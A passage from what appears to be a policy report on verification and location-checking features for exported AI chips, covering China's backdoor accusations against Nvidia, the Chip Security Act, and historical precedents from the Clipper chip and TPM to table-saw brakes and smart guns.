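The sales a chipmaker loses by adding an unpopular feature also depend on whether its competitors add it. Customers can switch to another supplier if only Nvidia has the feature, but if every American chip has it, they can avoid it only by buying from a maker outside the reach of US rules or by using older machines. An industry-wide rule therefore protects each company from losing sales to the others, although it could help Chinese competitors.

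### China's accusation and Nvidia's answer

The clearest evidence of distrust comes from China's government. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company sold in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the notice, which required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security. A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law.

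*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Chinese regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. A reader's comment under the post quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who was sceptical because the regulator gave few details. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

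The timing suggests that a proposal can create distrust before any product exists. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia did not present its location software until December. A chipmaker may therefore come under suspicion if its government talks about requiring a mechanism, even if the company refuses to add one.

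The summons is weaker evidence about what Chinese buyers wanted. It came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales. An estimate cited by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund put Chinese demand for the chip at 1.8 million a year, so many companies apparently wanted to buy it. The regulator may have had a real security concern, but China also wants its companies to use Chinese hardware, and a public warning about an American chip would have served that goal even if the regulator had no such concern.

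Nvidia answered at greater length in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found or stole it could attack all the systems that rely on those chips. Nvidia says its GPUs are used in equipment such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cites the failure of the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s.

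Nvidia's security argument is strong against a remote off-switch with one master key. It is weaker against designs such as offline licensing, which need no remote access, although a stolen or withheld signature could still cause trouble. It hardly applies to a chip that signs a random number so that a verifier can time the reply, because the signature gives the verifier no control over the chip.

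In its statement, Nvidia contrasts "optional software features, controlled by the user" with permanent hardware controls, and supports diagnostics and monitoring that customers know about and agree to. The voluntary version of Fleet Intelligence met those conditions. The version that Nvidia made compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States in November 2026 is still software that customers know about, but it is no longer optional for them.

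### Does a location check threaten the buyer?

Supporters of location checks reply that knowing where a chip is does not require the power to disable it. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, told AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would not reveal what the customer was doing with the chip or exactly where it was. He distinguishes this from geofencing, which restricts or disables a chip outside an approved area. He thinks a remote shutdown feature could create an opening for attackers, but that a location check adds no real one.

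The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law disagrees, arguing in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that a mandate could weaken security and that location methods may be too brittle to work at scale. Which side is right depends on the design. A chip that only signs a challenge uses a function it already has, whereas a program that runs on every server and sends data to an outside company gives attackers another target. A central collection of those reports would also be attractive to spies.

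The Chip Security Act also gives buyers only limited legal assurance against kill switches. Under one clause, the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this clause in a reply to the bill's critics and describes the act as explicitly forbidding kill switches. But the clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

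Foreign buyers have some reason to worry that stricter rules will follow. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. His plan may never become law, but a buyer choosing equipment for the next five years has to consider it. Supporters' assurance would be more convincing if the chip had no circuit or firmware for remote shutdown and independent engineers could confirm this.

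### Could verification increase exports?

Location checks could let American companies sell more chips. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, broad BIS restrictions hinder smuggling but encourage foreign customers to buy Chinese alternatives, while generous export approvals allow more smuggling. If officials could check where chips went, they could approve more sales with less risk. Burga makes the same argument about countries that the United States only partly trusts, and AI Frontiers mentions "swing states" that have good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

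The government has already tried a version of this bargain. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS offered authorisations to certain foreign data-centre operators if they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. Delay-based checks were one suggested method. The offer was part of a system of country tiers that the Trump administration set out to replace in 2025.

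The potential gain grew in November 2026, when a new US rule introduced licence requirements for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says the four Asian countries had been the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia warned in July that restrictions on Southeast Asia could materially affect its business. If reliable location checks made these licences easier to get, the extra sales could pay for the checks many times over. In the earlier example, selling 0.33% more chips would cover a cost of $100 per chip.

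However, a chipmaker has to pay for the mechanism before it knows whether the government will relax any controls. O'Gara and colleagues think officials would need extremely high confidence before rolling back an existing control. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department define a set of security features in advance and promise that new restrictions would not apply to hardware that has them. A company could then include the exemption in its business plan. An amendment text dated 28 June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have Commerce develop incentives for industry-wide adoption and analyse what the mechanisms would cost, but it does not promise an exemption.

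Accurate checks would also end some existing sales. A smuggled chip earns its manufacturer the same profit as any other if the first buyer paid the normal price. McGuire argues that Southeast Asia's imports largely replaced demand that used to go directly to China. If smugglers took 140,000 chips in 2024 and each chip earned the manufacturer $30,000 in gross profit, the total would be $4.2 billion. This figure is very rough because AI Frontiers reports an estimate of about 100,000 smuggled chips, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Nvidia maintains that diversion is insignificant, in which case the company would lose little by stopping it.

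Supporters don't always assume scarcity consistently. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that every chip sold to an adversary means one less for American firms, which assumes that makers can't produce enough for everyone. But if chips are that scarce, every extra chip exported to Malaysia also means one less for American firms. Verification would then mostly change who gets the chips, and would increase total sales only when production could grow. Scarcity would also reduce the sales that chipmakers lose when verification blocks smuggling, because other customers would buy those chips.

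### Have buyers actually switched?

Nvidia's falling sales in China are not evidence that customers left because of security features, since US export controls had already removed its best products from that market. The company's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

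Chinese policy is another cause. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 exports, TRT World reported that analysts doubted the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that American policy does not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI hardware. Sales totals don't show whether a Chinese company bought a domestic chip because it couldn't get an Nvidia one, because officials told it to, or because it feared a backdoor.

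Investors did not seem alarmed when Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) reports that shares in Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius, which the requirement could affect, rose about 9% afterwards. But share prices respond to many things, and shareholders may have been relieved that the new measures were not harsher, so the companies' next orders will be better evidence of the requirement's effect.

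Neoclouds in places such as Australia and the Netherlands are a better test than China of whether distrust of tracking drives buyers away from Nvidia, because they can still buy American accelerators and their governments are not trying to drive Nvidia out. If that distrust is strong, these companies should start buying more from Nvidia's competitors than similar US companies, which do not have to use the tool. The comparison would be much harder to interpret in Southeast Asia, because the new licence requirements arrived there in the same month.

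## What happened to earlier controls built into computer hardware?

Earlier controls built into computer hardware had mixed results. The Clipper chip, a separate encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, found few buyers outside the government. Building a control into a commodity chip did not guarantee success either. Intel put an identification number in its mainstream processor in 1999 and dropped it from the next one. The controls that lasted mostly gave buyers something they wanted or protected the seller's income. Of the six cases examined here, only the locked start-up of phones and game consoles has stayed present, switched on and checked for decades even when owners objected.

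### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that could encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone if both people on the call had one. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), by a former AT&T researcher, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly planned an alternative. AT&T recalled the original model and replaced it with one containing the government's chip, and in return the government agreed to buy a significant quantity.

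The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on 16 April as part of a voluntary programme. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how it worked. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Commerce Department and one at the Treasury. With every call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Under this system, which officials called key escrow, police who intercepted a call could read the serial number, take a court order to both departments, combine the two halves and decrypt the conversation.

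In exchange, users got a stronger cipher. Its keys were 80 bits long instead of the usual 56, so trying every key would take an attacker about 16.8 million (2²⁴) times as many attempts. The government kept the cipher secret so that no manufacturer could offer the stronger encryption without also giving the government access.

But nobody had to use the system. The Secretary of Commerce approved it for federal use in February 1994, on the recommendation of the department's standards agency, NIST. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) described it as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. NIST had received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The opposition was partly organised, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, forwarded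 225 of the comments. One industry organisation and 20 individuals pointed out that criminals were unlikely to use the system. Optional safety hardware has the same problem, because smugglers are unlikely to use it.

US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. According to Blaze, officials offered companies another incentive by presenting key escrow as a way to sell strong encryption abroad. BIS made a similar offer to chipmakers in 2023, when it said it might exempt chips with suitable safety features from some restrictions.

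Few devices were sold. In a February 1993 letter and briefing to the White House, FBI director Sessions (1993) described a plan to buy 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each. The National Research Council found that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996, including models without a Clipper chip. If the government bought as many as it planned, it accounted for most of the sales. In a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

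Low sales made the system expensive per phone. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 phones had contained the chip, the running cost would have been about $1,070 per phone a year, roughly the price of the phone itself. The same two departments were to hold keys for an encryption card for military computers, and the NSA had asked suppliers for 750,000 of those. Spreading the running cost over both the phones and the cards would have reduced it to about $21 per device a year. The military could order the cards for its own network, but private callers had no reason to want an escrowed phone.

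In 1994, Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip that would have let users keep its strong encryption without giving the government usable access. He doesn't think a better design would have saved the chip, though. Software could already do much of what the chip did at almost no extra cost, so the government was asking people to pay for hardware they did not need. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules for encryption. NIST withdrew its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) as obsolete in October 2015.

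The Clipper chip never got into ordinary telephones, so it barely passed the first stage. A government trying to control AI accelerators is in a stronger position, because nobody can replace an accelerator with free software and only a few companies can make one. But buyers could still avoid a restricted chip if an unrestricted one were offered alongside it. Nvidia's warning about Clipper fits best when a design also depends on a central store of keys.

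### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that its next mainstream processor, the Pentium III, would contain a unique serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping more secure and help prevent software piracy. The company made about 85% of the world's computer processors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*, but that coverage was not enough for the control to survive.

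Intel originally planned to let websites read each chip's serial number by default. Privacy groups announced a boycott, with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". The Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking* reports that Intel gave way within hours. Intel could do this by changing the software, without redesigning the chip. An Intel document for computer makers, published by The Register (2000), says the company changed the default setting to off.

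Critics doubted that a software switch would protect anyone. Democracy Now! reported that consumer and privacy groups had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and that people with the right technical skills could secretly obtain the numbers. Customers could also buy a processor from Intel's rival AMD, whose chips had no such number.

In April 2000 an unnamed Intel source told Wired that the next processor would not have the number because the benefits were too small to justify the damage to Intel's reputation (article copied to the mailing list Politech, 2000). Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy was the reason. The Register (2000) blamed both customers' suspicion and a lack of interest from software companies. These explanations are compatible, because Intel was taking criticism for a feature that brought in no money if hardly any programs used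 the number.

Most Pentium IIIs had the serial number, but it was usually switched off and rarely checked. It was also weak evidence, because the chip did not sign it and a website had to trust whatever software on the customer's computer reported. In 2008 Intel began shipping chips with a better version, Enhanced Privacy ID, which lets a chip prove with a signature that it is a genuine member of a group without revealing which member it is. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion of these keys. Most owners have probably never heard of it, which suggests that people objected less to an identity inside the chip than to strangers using it to track them online.

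Data-centre operators have less reason than consumers to object to an identifier, since they already keep inventories and their suppliers know who they are. But they still have trade secrets to protect, and foreign operators may distrust the US government. Large operators also have more bargaining power. A privacy group in 1999 had to persuade millions of consumers, but Nvidia would have to take notice if two or three of its largest customers refused a feature.

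### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia tried a usage limit of its own in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards to earn Ethereum, a digital currency that then paid people for repeating a particular calculation, and gamers could not find cards in shops. Nvidia also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2018, when cryptocurrency prices fell, leaving it with too many unsold cards while miners sold off their used ones.

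On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. The company said the limit relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. It also announced a separate line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, built from chips that did not meet the specification for gaming cards. These had no mining limit but could not connect to a screen. Nvidia was therefore selling a restricted commodity product alongside a dedicated unrestricted one, the reverse of most proposals for AI safety hardware.

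Nvidia caused the first failure itself in March 2021, when it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. It then withdrew the driver. From mid-May it shipped new RTX 3060s that required a later driver, and it extended the limit to newly made versions of most of its other current gaming cards, but not to the top model, the RTX 3090. Nvidia told investors that over 80% of its shipments of that generation of gaming cards in the quarter ending 1 August had the limit.

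The limiter therefore covered a high share of new cards within about six months, but it did not last as a barrier. In August 2021 independent programmers released mining software that brought limited cards up to roughly 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 others restored full speed. Between those two releases, Nvidia shipped some later models with revised versions of the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and in October testers found that a new Nvidia driver had quietly removed the limit.

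The dedicated mining cards did no better. They brought in $155 million in the quarter to early May 2021 and $266 million in the next, when Nvidia had expected about $400 million. Revenue fell to $105 million and $24 million in the following two quarters. The year's total of $550 million equaled about 4% of Nvidia's $12.5 billion gaming revenue. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that miners had spent about $15 billion on graphics cards, although that estimate covers a somewhat different period and includes AMD's cards.

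Falling cryptocurrency prices and China's crackdown on mining explain some of the drop. Resale value probably mattered too, because a miner could sell a used gaming card to a gamer but had little chance of selling a CMP, which could not drive a screen. Miners could also buy from AMD, which said in March 2021 that it would not block mining or any other workload on its cards.

Nvidia's limit was present and, at first, switched on, but nobody checked whether cards were still enforcing it. In principle, an AI chipmaker could do better by requiring attestation, blocking old firmware and refusing support to customers who tampered with their chips. A cloud company with a support contract would have much more to lose from tampering than an anonymous miner, though a smuggler would not.

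Ethereum mining was also fairly easy to recognise, since every miner had to run the same calculation. AI training is more varied and easier to disguise.

### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security processor that stores keys and keeps a record of the software a computer has loaded. It can sign that record, a precursor to the attestation in AI chips. The TPM took more than two decades to go from an industry project to a requirement for new versions of Windows.

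Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in 1999 to develop what became the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The first TPMs were separate chips soldered to the main board, mostly in business computers, and manufacturers usually shipped them switched off. Critics suspected that the alliance wanted to control what people could do with their own machines. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in 2002 that the technology could let media and software companies lock down files and shut out competitors. Microsoft had more ambitious plans for such hardware at the time, but later abandoned most of them.

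The controls that survived were useful to the computer's owner. In 2007 Microsoft released Windows Vista with BitLocker, a program that encrypts a computer's disk and can keep the key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). If an employee left a laptop on a train, the company no longer had to assume that a thief could read the files. In the same year the US Defense Department began to require TPMs in many of its new computers, which gave manufacturers another reason to include them.

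From 2013 Intel offered a version of the TPM that ran as firmware on security hardware already in its chips, and AMD developed its own. Computer makers could then provide the TPM's functions without buying a separate chip. Microsoft used its control of Windows to make the TPM nearly universal. From 28 July 2016, it required new computer models that shipped with Windows 10 to have TPM 2.0 switched on. In June 2021 it announced that Windows 11 would also require TPM 2.0, with exceptions for some specialised systems.

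The announcement caused a brief rush for separate modules, and one technology executive saw their price rise from about $25 to about $100 in half a day. Many of those buyers didn't need one, because their processors already contained a firmware TPM that they only had to turn on. In a survey of about 30 million business computers that year, the software company Lansweeper found that only about half the workstations met the TPM requirement. Some of the rest had no suitable TPM, and others had one that was disabled.

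Even Microsoft could not replace the installed stock of PCs quickly. Windows 11 came out in October 2021 but did not overtake Windows 10 worldwide until July 2025, according to StatCounter's web-traffic figures. PCs last for years, and most owners had no urgent reason to buy another. AI computing power is growing so fast that a feature in every new accelerator would spread much sooner.

The TPM eventually passed all three stages for many users. The function is in almost every new PC, it is on by default, and someone often checks it. An employer may block a laptop from the company network unless its TPM confirms that it started up properly. Since 2021 Riot Games has required people who play its shooter Valorant on Windows 11 to have a TPM, to make it harder for banned cheaters to return. These checks control access to a network or a game, but they don't stop the computer from working or report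 it to a government.

Computer makers can also resist such controls. In 2020 Microsoft announced Pluton, a security processor built into the main processor that can act as a TPM and receives firmware updates through Windows. When Lenovo shipped its first laptops with Pluton in 2022, it left Pluton turned off, and Dell said Pluton did not fit its approach to hardware security. Microsoft had enough power to require a TPM, but it did not force these companies to use Pluton.

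China objected to depending on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a foreign security chip, and developed a rival standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, with Chinese encryption methods. The second version of the TPM can support several countries' methods, including China's. This is a useful precedent for an attestation standard that rival governments might accept, though agreeing on encryption methods is far easier than agreeing on who may inspect a data centre.

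Nvidia is in some ways in a stronger position than Microsoft was. It designs the accelerators, signs their firmware and supplies the software that most customers use to program them, so it could make attestation a condition of updates or support without first persuading a group of computer makers. It used some of that power when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### Intel SGX

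Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) have fared differently in different markets. SGX lets a program keep code and data in an enclave, a protected part of memory that even the operating system should not be able to read. The chip can also attest to the enclave's contents. Intel introduced SGX in its mainstream Core processors in 2015.

The best-known use of SGX on home computers protected film studios. The official software for playing 4K Blu-ray discs on a PC required a processor with SGX, which made the films harder for viewers to copy. Computer makers could leave SGX off, and few everyday programs needed it. At first, Intel also controlled which developers could run finished enclaves, so a small software company needed Intel's approval before offering customers a product that used one.

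Researchers repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, beginning with a serious attack called Foreshadow in 2018. Intel issued fixes, but it had to keep maintaining a complicated feature that most consumers didn't use. It dropped SGX from the 11th generation of Core processors, whose desktop versions went on sale in March 2021, so the official software could no longer play 4K discs on new Intel PCs.

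A week or so after those desktop chips went on sale, Intel launched new Xeon server processors with SGX. The best of them could protect up to 512 gigabytes in enclaves, about 4,000 times the 128 megabytes that early consumer chips typically set aside. Cloud companies wanted this protection because some of their customers would not put medical or financial data on a rented machine if the cloud company's staff might be able to read it. Intel charged more for models that allowed larger enclaves.

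In the server market, SGX has passed all three stages. Customers choose it, switch it on and check the attestation before they send data. On consumer chips it was present for roughly five years but often unused. The checking stage also depended on Intel, which in April 2025 closed the online service that had verified attestations from many of the older chips. An enclave on such a chip might still run, but it could no longer prove to an outsider in the usual way that it was genuine.

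AI accelerators are sold much like server processors. A few large companies buy most of them, and many of these companies have customers who want their data protected from the operator. SGX's history therefore suggests that the confidential computing in Nvidia's H100 and later chips can probably survive on commercial demand. It provides little evidence about whether features that would report the buyer to a government could survive.

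Security that satisfies a cloud customer may be too weak for a treaty. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from up-to-date servers using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. They also showed that stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. A bank may accept this risk if it trusts the cloud company to keep attackers away from the servers, but a treaty inspector can't rely on the owner to do that.

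### Secure boot in phones and game consoles

Game consoles show what a company will do to restrict its customers' hardware when its income depends on the restriction. Nintendo put a lockout chip in the console it launched in the United States in 1985, and a matching chip in each authorised game cartridge. If the two chips' signals did not match, the console kept resetting. Publishers who wanted to sell games for the console had to accept Nintendo's terms and pay the company. When Atari Games found a way to make compatible cartridges without permission, Nintendo went to court, and in 1992 a US appeals court upheld an order against Atari Games.

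Modern consoles do much the same with secure boot. The incentive is clearest at Microsoft. One of its executives testified in 2021 that the company had never made a profit on the sale of an Xbox console. It earns money from games and subscriptions instead, including a commission on games that other companies sell through its store. When owners play copied games, Microsoft loses the sales that would make up for its loss on the console.

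Apple profits from the iPhone itself, but secure boot also supports its App Store, which opened in 2008 and usually takes a commission of up to 30% on digital sales. Every iPhone checks for Apple's signature on its software when it starts, and the owner cannot turn this check off in the settings. Apple said in January 2025 that 2.35 billion of its devices of all kinds were in use. Customers mostly accept the restriction because it also protects them from malicious software and they like the phone for other reasons.

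These companies check the result and act on it. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from its online gaming service, and press reports put the number as high as a million. The consoles could still play games offline, but their owners had lost much of what they paid for. Microsoft could do this because it ran a service that customers wanted. An AI chip smuggled into a private data centre does not need to connect to such a service, although its owner might want the maker's software updates and repairs.

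A lock built into every unit can also put the same flaw in every unit. In April 2018 researchers disclosed a weakness in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo had sold 17.8 million of the consoles by the end of March. It could not rewrite the code in consoles that had already left the factory, so later that year it began selling consoles with a corrected chip. It also relied on the courts, and in 2022 a member of a group that sold devices for running pirated games received a 40-month prison sentence in the United States.

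Sony's PlayStation 3 is the closest precedent for an AI accelerator. When Sony launched it in 2006, owners could install the Linux operating system and use the console as an ordinary computer. It was cheap for its speed, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory eventually linked 1,760 consoles into a supercomputer. On 1 April 2010 Sony released an update that removed the Linux option, citing security concerns. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and to games that required the newer software.

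The Air Force machine didn't need Sony's network and could keep running on the old software, but its operators had to worry that repaired or newer consoles might no longer run Linux. Consumers sued Sony over the lost function, and the company agreed to a settlement in 2016. For a data-centre owner wondering what a chipmaker might do with a future firmware update, this is a more relevant precedent than the Clipper chip.

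Governments can limit a manufacturer's control over its devices as well as use it. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones from March 2024. The phones still start only Apple's system software, so the law changed what Apple could use the mechanism for without removing it.

AI accelerators already use secure boot, but Nvidia has less reason than a console maker to extend it to usage limits, because it makes most of its profit when it sells the chip. Its virtual-GPU software, which divides one data-centre chip among several users, is an exception. Nvidia charges for that software by licence, and a virtual GPU that fails to obtain one slows down.

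## How did safety devices in other industries reach every product?

Airbags and stability control are in every new American car because the law eventually required them. Tracking dots spread through colour laser printers because manufacturers agreed with governments to include them and told customers almost nothing. Table saws that stop when they touch a finger and handguns that only their owners can fire have always been optional, and most buyers still buy the ordinary versions.

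### Airbags and stability control

General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars in the 1974 to 1976 model years. It sold about 10,000 cars with them and then dropped the option. The US government had first proposed an airbag requirement in 1969, but carmakers and successive administrations fought over the idea for two decades. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for automatic protection, which meant either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not justified the cancellation. A new rule then phased in automatic protection between the 1987 and 1990 model years, though many carmakers met it with the cheaper belts. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

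The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, estimates that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also did harm. More than 290 people, many of them children, died between 1990 and 2008 after airbags inflated in low-speed crashes. From 1998, owners at particular risk could get permission for an on-off switch, so even this mandate allowed exceptions.

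Electronic stability control (ESC) spread more easily. When a car starts to skid, its computer brakes individual wheels to help the driver keep control. Cars with anti-lock brakes already had much of the hardware, so adding ESC cost only about $111 per car. About 29% of new light vehicles had it in the 2006 model year, and manufacturers planned to reach 71% by 2011 without a mandate.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made electronic stability control (ESC) compulsory in the US. Each manufacturer had to fit ESC to 55% of the light vehicles it made in the year from September 2008, 75% in the second year, 95% in the third and all of them from September 2011. NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards* explains that this schedule was faster than the agency first proposed. The agency let manufacturers postpone the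 required warning lights and controls until the end of the phase-in so that drivers would get the main benefit sooner.

Before the mandate, NHTSA estimated that ESC would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. It later estimated that ESC saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015. Not all of these were due to the mandate, since most new cars would probably have had ESC anyway. Heavy-truck buyers were less interested in ESC. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015) projected that only about 34% of new truck tractors would have it in 2018 without a mandate.

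The same three-year timetable would cover AI chips much faster than it covered cars, because the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. Suppose the installed stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as assumed earlier, and the share of new computing power with a feature is 55% in the first year, 75% in the second and 95% in the third. The feature would then reach 33% of the stock after one year, 58% after two and 80% after three. If every new chip had it from the first day, it would reach 94% after three years, but the phase-in gives chipmakers time to adapt.

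### The saw that stops at a finger

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented a safety brake for table saws in 1999. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and the signal changes when the blade touches skin. A brake then stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving only a shallow cut.

Gass offered the design to the large toolmakers. Ryobi came close to signing a licence in 2002 but never did, according to Hackaday (2017). It would have paid 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8% if the whole industry adopted the brake. Gass recalled that companies turned him down because "safety doesn't sell", according to LAist. He and his partners started their own company, SawStop, and in 2003 petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set a standard that would in effect require such brakes. Saws with the brake went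 on sale in 2004.

The commission's estimates strongly supported a mandate. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) counts about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, costing a total of $3.97 billion. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Over a small bench saw's ten-year life, injuries cost about $3,500 per saw, and the commission assumed that the brake would prevent 90% of that. Building the brake into a bench saw would cost $193 to $651, plus about $118 for replacement parts.

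CPSC put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That range appears to assume the brake prevents all of the injuries. Using the agency's own figure of 90% lowers it to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still large.

Bench saws started at about $139, while SawStop's cheapest model cost $900. Buyers could see that difference in the shop, but they would benefit from the safety device only if they had an accident, which they probably did not expect. Even then, part of the benefit would go to insurers and employers. CPSC expected a mandate to more than double the price of the cheapest saws and cut sales by 17% to 50%.

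Toolmakers also had to consider lawsuits. A man injured by a Ryobi saw argued that the company should have used a brake like SawStop's. The jury found him 35% at fault but awarded him $1.5 million, according to Midpage's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011), and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The threat of such verdicts did not lead the industry to change. In 2015 and 2016 the standards organisation UL held votes on adding the brake requirement to its voluntary standards, and both failed.

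Patents made the dispute worse. Bosch developed a rival saw that pulled the blade below the table, but SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which barred the saw from import and sale in January 2017. *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, by the Power Tool Institute, the trade group that opposed the mandate, claims that SawStop consistently declined to license its other patents. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024), two CPSC commissioners note that SawStop offered to give up one of its more than 100 patents, but only after a mandate. SawStop then sued Felder, which makes another safety saw.

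The large companies first turned down a licence from SawStop, and later argued that a mandate would give the market to SawStop. Both sides had a point. A chip mandate could cause the same problem if it favoured a mechanism that one chipmaker had patented, which is a reason to base it on an open design or a performance test that several designs can pass. CPSC chose a performance test, which required saws to limit the cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second. Competitors still feared that any practical way to pass would infringe a SawStop patent.

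The commission began the rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in November 2023. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that it might be close to a final vote, but the vote did not take place. On 20 August 2025, under new leadership, the commission announced that it would drop the proposal along with others that "no longer align with agency priorities", according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. It formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), and any future attempt will have to start with a new one. In September 2026 the commission was still removing old regulations (CPSC, 2026) and showed no sign of reviving the proposal. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that bills in California and Illinois had also stalled.

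The blade guard, an older safety device, shows that a feature has to stay in use as well as come with the product. From 2010 the industry's voluntary standard required an improved guard on new table saws, but CPSC found no decline in injuries through 2021. The guard gets in the way of some cuts, so people take it off. In a Power Tool Institute study of 299 accidents, more than half of the injured users whose saws came with the new guard had removed it. The brake rarely interferes with ordinary work. Users can switch it off to cut wet wood or metal, which would trigger it by mistake, but it comes back on when the saw restarts. A chip feature that slows down ordinary jobs would be more like the guard, because users would have a reason to disable it.

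### Smart guns

In 2002, New Jersey passed a law that tried to require personalised handguns, often called smart guns, before anyone was selling them. Only an authorised user can fire such a gun. According to the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019), manufacturers and dealers would be barred from selling other handguns in the state three years after smart guns reached shops. Guns for the police were exempt.

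The New Jersey law gave opponents a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every shop in the country. In 2014 the German company Armatix had a pistol, the iP1, that fired only near a special watch. It was already sold in Europe, but MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) reported that no American shop stocked it, partly because of the law. A Maryland dealer who had planned to sell it backed out after receiving death threats.

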